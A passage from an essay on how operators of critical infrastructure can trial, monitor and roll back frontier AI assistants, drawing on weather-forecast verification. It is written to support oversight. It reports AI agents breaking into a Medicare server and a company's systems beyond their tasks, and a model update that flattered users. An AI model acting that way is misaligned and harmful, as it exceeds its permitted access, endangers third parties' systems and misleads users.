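The trial in the last row would take more than four years, and the supplier would probably have retired the model by then. A strict rule can also reject a good assistant. If the true rate of dangerous errors were 1 in 20,000, about one in four 30-day trials would still include one and be stopped.

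The calculation also assumes that the judges notice every dangerous error. If they notice only 80%, the 6,000 plans count as only 4,800, and the limit becomes 1 in 1,600.

Correlated cases weaken the result further, as they do in forecasting. Many switching plans are nearly the same, because they involve the same substation or follow the same template. If the plans come in groups of ten, and the correlation between errors within a group is 0.5, then 6,000 plans provide roughly as much evidence as

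6,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1,090 independent ones

and the limit rises to about 1 in 360. A month in spring also contains no ice storms or summer peaks in demand, however many plans the company collects.

Simulation can help with rare situations that engineers can describe. For example, one job in 1,000 might take place when the grid has already lost a major line, so the 30-day trial would include only about six such jobs. Engineers could simulate 3,000 more. If the assistant drafted them all without a dangerous error, engineers could be 95% confident that its error rate in that situation was below 1 in 1,000. The situation would then account for no more than one dangerous draft per million jobs overall. This estimate depends on the simulated jobs resembling real ones, and simulation can't cover situations that engineers haven't thought of.

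The planted errors measure the other half of the risk, which is whether staff and software catch a bad draft. If the checks miss four of 200 planted errors, the true miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. Combining this with the shadow-mode limit gives

1/2,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 40,000

for the rate of dangerous plans that get through. The confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%, because either limit could be wrong. At 73,000 plans a year, this still allows almost two dangerous plans.

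Even this may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. An outdated record of which switches are open, for example, could mislead both the assistant and the simulation. Staff may also check more carefully during the trial than they will later. With 200 planted errors among 12,000 plans, they would be used to finding an error in about one plan in 60, and they may look less closely afterwards if real errors are much rarer.

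### Too slow, too expensive or falsely reassuring?

The four stages take more than six months, and AI companies may release a better model before the trial is finished. Forecasting centres have a similar problem. Buizza and colleagues describe full parallel tests as so expensive that ECMWF can realistically complete only one or two a year. ECMWF upgrades its seasonal forecasting system, which looks months ahead, only about every five years, and it skips several versions of the model in between without fully evaluating their seasonal forecasts.

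A power company could skip model versions too. It would miss some improvements, but it would know how the version in use behaves on its own grid. The second trial should be faster, because the past cases, planted errors and scoring software already exist. Shortening the trial just because the supplier calls an update minor would be risky. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in which it had expected users to notice little difference.

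Delay can still do harm. If planners working alone produced a dangerous plan once in 5,000 jobs, and the assistant halved that rate, waiting six months would mean about seven dangerous plans instead of four. But the company would not know the assistant halved the rate until it had run much of the trial. If there is good early evidence of a large benefit, it would make sense to move to supervised use sooner while keeping all the existing checks.

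The time and staff needed for testing are a more serious obstacle for small utilities. One that writes 10 plans a day would need 600 days to collect 6,000, and might not have engineers to spare for the scoring. Twenty such utilities together could collect that many in 30 days and share the judges. They could also pay an outside group to do the evaluation. Buizza and colleagues report that ECMWF already does this for the forecasts of air quality and atmospheric composition it runs for the EU's Copernicus programme. Outside contractors do most of the scientific evaluation before each upgrade and assess the operational system every quarter.

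Even with shared results, each utility would still need a short local trial, because each has its own records, equipment names and data formats. Shared results also would not protect against a model flaw that affects all 20 utilities at once. A very small utility might reasonably decide that the assistant would save too little time to justify even this much testing.

The objection that trials can be falsely reassuring is the most serious, because it applies even when everyone follows the procedure. Managers may remember that the assistant passed and forget how little the trial could show about rare failures. Reporting the error limit beside the word "pass" would help, but keeping the checks that the trial relied on matters more. If the company dropped the simulation and the second person's approval because of its 30 clean days, its evidence would still be consistent with 37 dangerous plans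 a year, and nothing would stop those plans from reaching the crews.

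## What has to be watched after the switch, and can the old system be restored?

Forecasting centres keep scoring a model for as long as it stays in service, because even a long trial misses some faults. ECMWF launched Cycle 49r1 of its physics-based system on 12 November 2024, after the usual tests. The new cycle widened the spread of the ensemble, which helped its forecasts of wind near the ground. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that ECMWF noticed only after the launch that, as a side effect, some ensemble members gave rather extreme scenarios. ECMWF left the cycle in service because it was better on most measures, and expected to reduce the spread in a later cycle.

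Operators that rent a frontier model have to watch it at least as closely. They usually can't repair the model themselves, so being able to return to the old system is also more important for them.

### Scores, public pages and corrections

ECMWF tracks headline scores that it chose with its member states. One is the share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors, which fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. Representatives of those states review the results every year. They welcomed the latest results, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, although the same evaluation showed that other centres had overtaken ECMWF in some short-range forecasts of weather near the ground.

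Public scores let outsiders check a centre's claims. NOAA says on its page *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* that its hybrid ensemble consistently outperforms both the AI ensemble and the physics-based one, and it links to the current scores for all three. The claim is too broad, because the hybrid is known to be weak at forecasting hurricane intensity.

Some faults barely affect the usual scores. In June 2026 the National Weather Service corrected its physics-based global ensemble because the output files contained impossible negative values for sunlight. The software had stored three radiation quantities to only three significant digits, and the correction raised this to six. The weather forecast was unaffected, but a company that predicts solar power from these files could have put the negative numbers straight into its calculations. The repair could also cause trouble for users,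 so the service reminded them to check that their software could handle changes in how the files scale numbers.

A lasting deterioration in one measure is not always a reason to restore the old system. An upgrade in 2021 increased ECMWF's errors in total cloud cover, and four years later they had not come down. But the same upgrade improved its forecasts of sunlight, because changes in the amount of cloud and in its thickness partly offset each other. Going back to the old version would have given solar farms worse forecasts.

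### A reference that does not change

A live forecast's score depends on the weather as well as the model. To separate the two, ECMWF also scores forecasts from ERA5, a reanalysis produced with one version of its forecasting system. That version doesn't change, so when its forecasts get worse, the weather was probably harder to predict.

These invented temperature errors show how the comparison works:

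| Year | Live model's error | Fixed system's error | Live model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00° | 2.50° | 20% |
| 2 | 2.20° | 2.75° | 20% |
| 3 | 1.98° | 2.25° | 12% |

In year 2 the live model's error rose by 10%, but so did the fixed system's. The weather was harder to forecast, and the model was as good as before. Year 3 is more worrying. The weather was easy to forecast that year, and although the live model had its lowest error so far, its error fell less than the fixed system's. A centre that looked only at the first column would have investigated year 2 instead of year 3.

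ECMWF's records contain partial equivalents of both situations. The skill of its rainfall forecasts began to fall in 2022, which Haiden and colleagues attribute to year-to-year variation because the ERA5 forecasts dipped too. But the live model's lead over ERA5 has also recovered since then, which suggests that it had narrowed for a while and that the weather may not explain the whole fall. In the latest cyclone season, the average error in ECMWF's three-day forecasts of storm position reached a record low of just under 150 km. But its advantage over ERA5 had been roughly constant for several years, so part of the record came from storms that were easier to predict.

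ECMWF also uses an even simpler reference, a "persistence" forecast that assumes the weather will stay as it is. In the southern hemisphere, recent weather was slightly more persistent, which probably helped reduce the model's errors. The improvement is more convincing in the northern hemisphere, where the model's errors fell even though persistence did worse.

No reference is perfect. The observations ERA5 receives change as satellites come and go, so its forecasts can change for reasons other than the weather. A fixed system also becomes outdated, and a centre has to start running its replacement before retiring it. A rainfall chart published by Buizza and colleagues in 2018 includes forecasts from both ERA5 and its predecessor, ERA-Interim. If forecasts from both systems get worse in the same year, the weather is a more likely explanation than a quirk of either one.

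### Fixed cases and a frozen model

An operator can adapt this method by keeping a set of test cases and, where possible, one version of the model unchanged, and rerunning both on a schedule. Suppose the power company whose assistant drafts 200 switching plans a day finds that twice as many drafts need correction in July as in January. The causes below would each produce different evidence.

| Drafts that need correction | January | July, if the jobs became harder | July, if an update made the model worse |
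|---|---|---|---|
| Current version, new jobs | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Current version, fixed cases | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Frozen January version, new jobs | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The company sees the same 8% in its daily work in both cases, but it can use the other two rows to decide whether to look for new kinds of job or call the supplier.

The fixed set has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. With 100 cases, a rise from four bad drafts to eight could easily be chance, while a rise from 20 to 40 in 500 cases would be hard to explain by chance. The company should also hold some cases back, because a supplier that keeps customers' requests could later train a model on them, and the scores would then improve without any improvement in the daily work. Substations and equipment change, so the company also needs to add new cases each year while it keeps scoring the old ones.

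The frozen version is harder to arrange, because the supplier may stop offering it. The company could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers. That model has to stay the same and be good enough for its errors to rise when the work gets harder. It need not be as good as the rented model, just as the ERA5 system need not be as good as ECMWF's live one.

A model that stays the same can still lose its advantage. In 2025 the best AI weather models could forecast about eight hours further ahead than ECMWF's physics-based model with the same accuracy. Haiden and colleagues found that this lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain the AI models on more recent analyses. Freezing a frontier model for years would have a similar effect, as the equipment, rules and vocabulary of the work changed from those the company had tested it on.

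### What is harder to monitor

Suppliers can change a model faster than most operators can test it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, then withdrew it days later. A hospital that ran the same test cases every day would probably have noticed that something had changed, but the tests could have revealed the flattery only if they included a case where the right answer was unwelcome. Suppliers can also cut off access abruptly, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

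Much of the work is also never clearly shown to be right or wrong. Forecasters eventually learn whether a forecast was right, though they sometimes have to wait for the data. ECMWF's September 2025 evaluation, for example, could use satellite measurements of sunlight only up to March. But if a grid operator refuses a request to take a line out of service, nobody ever learns whether the outage would have caused an overload. When researchers ran a set of AI agents silently on cancer patients' notes in 2025, they needed human reviewers to establish the right answers, and a hospital would have to keep paying for such reviews after the trial.

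Reviewing a random sample is the obvious economy, but it finds few rare errors. If the power company's engineers reviewed 2% of its 73,000 plans a year, they would see 1,460. If one draft in 2,000 were dangerous, the chance that the sample contained no dangerous drafts would be

(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 48%

The company therefore needs to keep the automatic checks on every draft. It should also encourage crews and planners to report near misses, which are more common than accidents.

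Staff behavior also has to be watched. Forecasters usefully correct for a model's known biases, but the same corrections introduce errors once an upgrade removes those biases. Planners could also start giving the assistant only easy jobs, which would lower its error rate even though the model had not improved.

The more dangerous change is that people stop checking the AI's output. The trial with cancer notes and the 2026 review of clinical AI both found signs that staff may follow a wrong suggestion, but neither shows how habits develop over years of routine use, when complacency seems most likely.

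Fixed cases cannot detect this, because no staff take part in them. The company has to keep planting errors after the trial, but less often, so that staff don't come to expect them. At two a week, it would have about 100 results a year. If staff and software missed 2% of the planted errors during the trial and 10% afterwards, that would be good evidence that the checks had weakened, but it might take most of a year to collect. Occasional shifts without the assistant would show whether planners could still do the job alone.

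### The Medicare breach

An AI agent can also affect an organisation that never chose to use it and so has no reason to monitor it. On 19 June 2026 (Australian time), an OpenAI agent broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

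The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information.

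| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the server is vulnerable | 88 |
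| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of it | 92 |

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about how long OpenAI had taken. The table shows three delays. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, by reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone outside the company. The news took another nine days to travel through the government, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff did not open for almost 36 hours.

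The direct harm seems to have been small. But the weakness was still there in September, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident might also have involved three other government systems. Such possibilities are harder to check months later, when the affected agencies may no longer have the relevant logs.

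Delays like the first one have occurred in other cases. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip. When another OpenAI agent spent days hacking the technology company Hugging Face, OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the attack, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

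The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, though it described the company as constructive afterwards. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked for malicious attacks, but uncertainty about whether this incident was something new meant that nobody considered its wider implications early on.

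### Reporting deadlines

Existing deadlines cover narrower situations than this one:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's ransomware rule | A business that pays a ransom | 72 hours after the payment | No, because nobody paid a ransom |
| EU AI Act | The provider of a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days after learning of the incident, depending on the harm | No, and the duties for high-risk systems have not yet started |
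| Australia's planned AI reporting rule | AI developers | Not yet set | Probably, since the breach prompted it |

The ransomware rule is in Part 3 of the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024*, and the 72-hour limit is in the Parliament of Australia's summary of the original bill, *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. Services Australia had few powers of its own. In its plans for breaches at outside organisations that hold Medicare numbers, it acknowledges that it cannot force them to share information, as iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports. A federal auditor has recommended giving it that power.

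If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour reporting limit, starting when it recorded the breach, the news would have come by 15 August, 26 days sooner. With a 15-day limit, it would have come by 27 August. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, so a reporting deadline should be paired with a duty to look for incidents. Without that duty, a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report.

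If deadlines are very short, an agency could receive many reports that turn out to be trivial, and a company may not know within three days what its agent did. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report would solve most of this. The first notice should go to a contact who is on duty at all hours. Services Australia already had a 24-hour security centre, but OpenAI sent its email elsewhere.

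On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include having officials consider time-bound reporting but set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to go further by making reporting mandatory and creating a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that there would be significant penalties. Legislation is due in 2027.

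### What a rollback needs

When monitoring finds a serious fault, the operator can restrict what the model does, wait for a correction or restore the old version. Weather centres mostly keep the new version and correct it. ECMWF left its AI model in service for six months with a known rainfall fault, which was tolerable because forecasters still had the physics-based model. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours even though it owned both versions. An ambulance service could not wait that long, so it needs a fallback under its own control.

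First, the old system must still exist and work. A spare computer is not enough. ECMWF had a second cluster in case the first broke down, but it would have run the same model with the same faults. When the National Weather Service retired several regional models on the day their replacement launched, users could no longer go back to them.

The old system also needs data it can read. After a year of using an AI assistant, a power company may have changed its forms, equipment names and file formats. New records might then lack a field that the old planning software needs. The company should therefore run some of each month's jobs through the old process from start to finish.

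People have to be able to run it, and there have to be enough of them. Suppose the planners could write 120 plans a day without the assistant instead of 200. They could postpone routine jobs for a weekend without much harm. But in July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, told operators of critical infrastructure to be ready to isolate systems for three months, according to iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026). If isolation cut off a model that the company reaches over the internet, the backlog after 90 days would be

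(200 − 120) × 90 = 7,200 plans

or 36 days of normal work. Some of those jobs would be repairs that had become urgent in the meantime.

Finally, the company needs to agree in advance what will trigger a return, and who can order it at three in the morning. For the switching-plan assistant, the triggers might be:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A dangerous error gets into an approved plan | Planners write every plan until engineers find the cause |
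| Errors on the fixed cases double | The company returns to the last version it tested, or to its planners if that version is gone |
| Staff and software miss more than 5% of planted errors | Planners write their own plans on half of the shifts while the company improves its checks |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | The assistant goes back to shadow mode |
| The service fails for 15 minutes | Planners take over urgent jobs |

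People will soon stop trusting a trigger that is too sensitive. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. If the company confirmed each alarm on a separate set of cases before acting, the chance would fall to about 12%. This step makes sense for a drift in quality, but not for a dangerous error that has already reached a crew.

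### Why a fallback costs more each year

For a weather centre, the main difficulty in running the old and new versions together is finding enough computing power at the busiest hour. At ECMWF in 2018, production used only about 20% of one cluster's capacity over a whole day, according to Buizza and colleagues. But use peaked at 85%, so running both versions at that hour would have needed about 170% of one cluster. Two clusters could have handled that, but with too little in reserve if either had failed.

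For an operator of frontier AI, keeping the old system usable mostly takes staff time. At first it takes little, because everyone remembers the old way of working. But if a tenth of the planners leave and are replaced each year, after five years about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) will have joined since the switch. They may never have written a plan without the AI's help, and the people who could teach them are leaving. The old software also still needs security updates, and engineers have to test every change to neighbouring systems against both the old and new planning processes.

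After several quiet years, managers will find this spending hard to defend. The case for keeping the exact old software weakens with time, since a fault present at launch has probably appeared by then. But the supplier can withdraw or alter the model in the fifth year as easily as in the first. A reasonable compromise is to retire the old software once the new system has been through every season, and keep a simpler manual procedure for urgent jobs that staff practise regularly.

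### What to ask for in a contract

A contract can reduce how often the company needs its fallback. It could ask the supplier to:

- keep the tested version available, and announce its retirement early enough for a new trial
- let the company run the old and new versions side by side before the change
- give notice of changes to the model, its standing instructions and its filters, and report emergency changes the same day
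- report incidents that involve the company's systems within 72 hours of discovering them, to a named contact who is always on duty
- keep logs of what the model read and did, and give the company access to them
- leave the company's test cases out of training

The notice period should be based on the length of the trial. The four stages of the example trial take 14 + 30 + 60 + 90 = 194 days, so with only three months' notice of a retirement, the company would have to either cut the trial short or work without the assistant for a while.

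Suppliers have reasons to resist, because every old version they keep takes up computers that could serve a newer one, and they need to be free to close a security hole at once. A large power company may still get most of the list, but a small water company will probably have to accept standard terms unless it negotiates jointly with others. Regulation in Australia does not yet fill this gap. *Independent review of the SOCI Act*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of a review of the country's critical-infrastructure law, lists AI services among the subjects that need further examination.

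Some risks remain whatever the contract says. No supplier can promise to keep a service running if its government orders it to stop. Services Australia could not have negotiated over the agent that entered its server, because it was not the customer in that incident.
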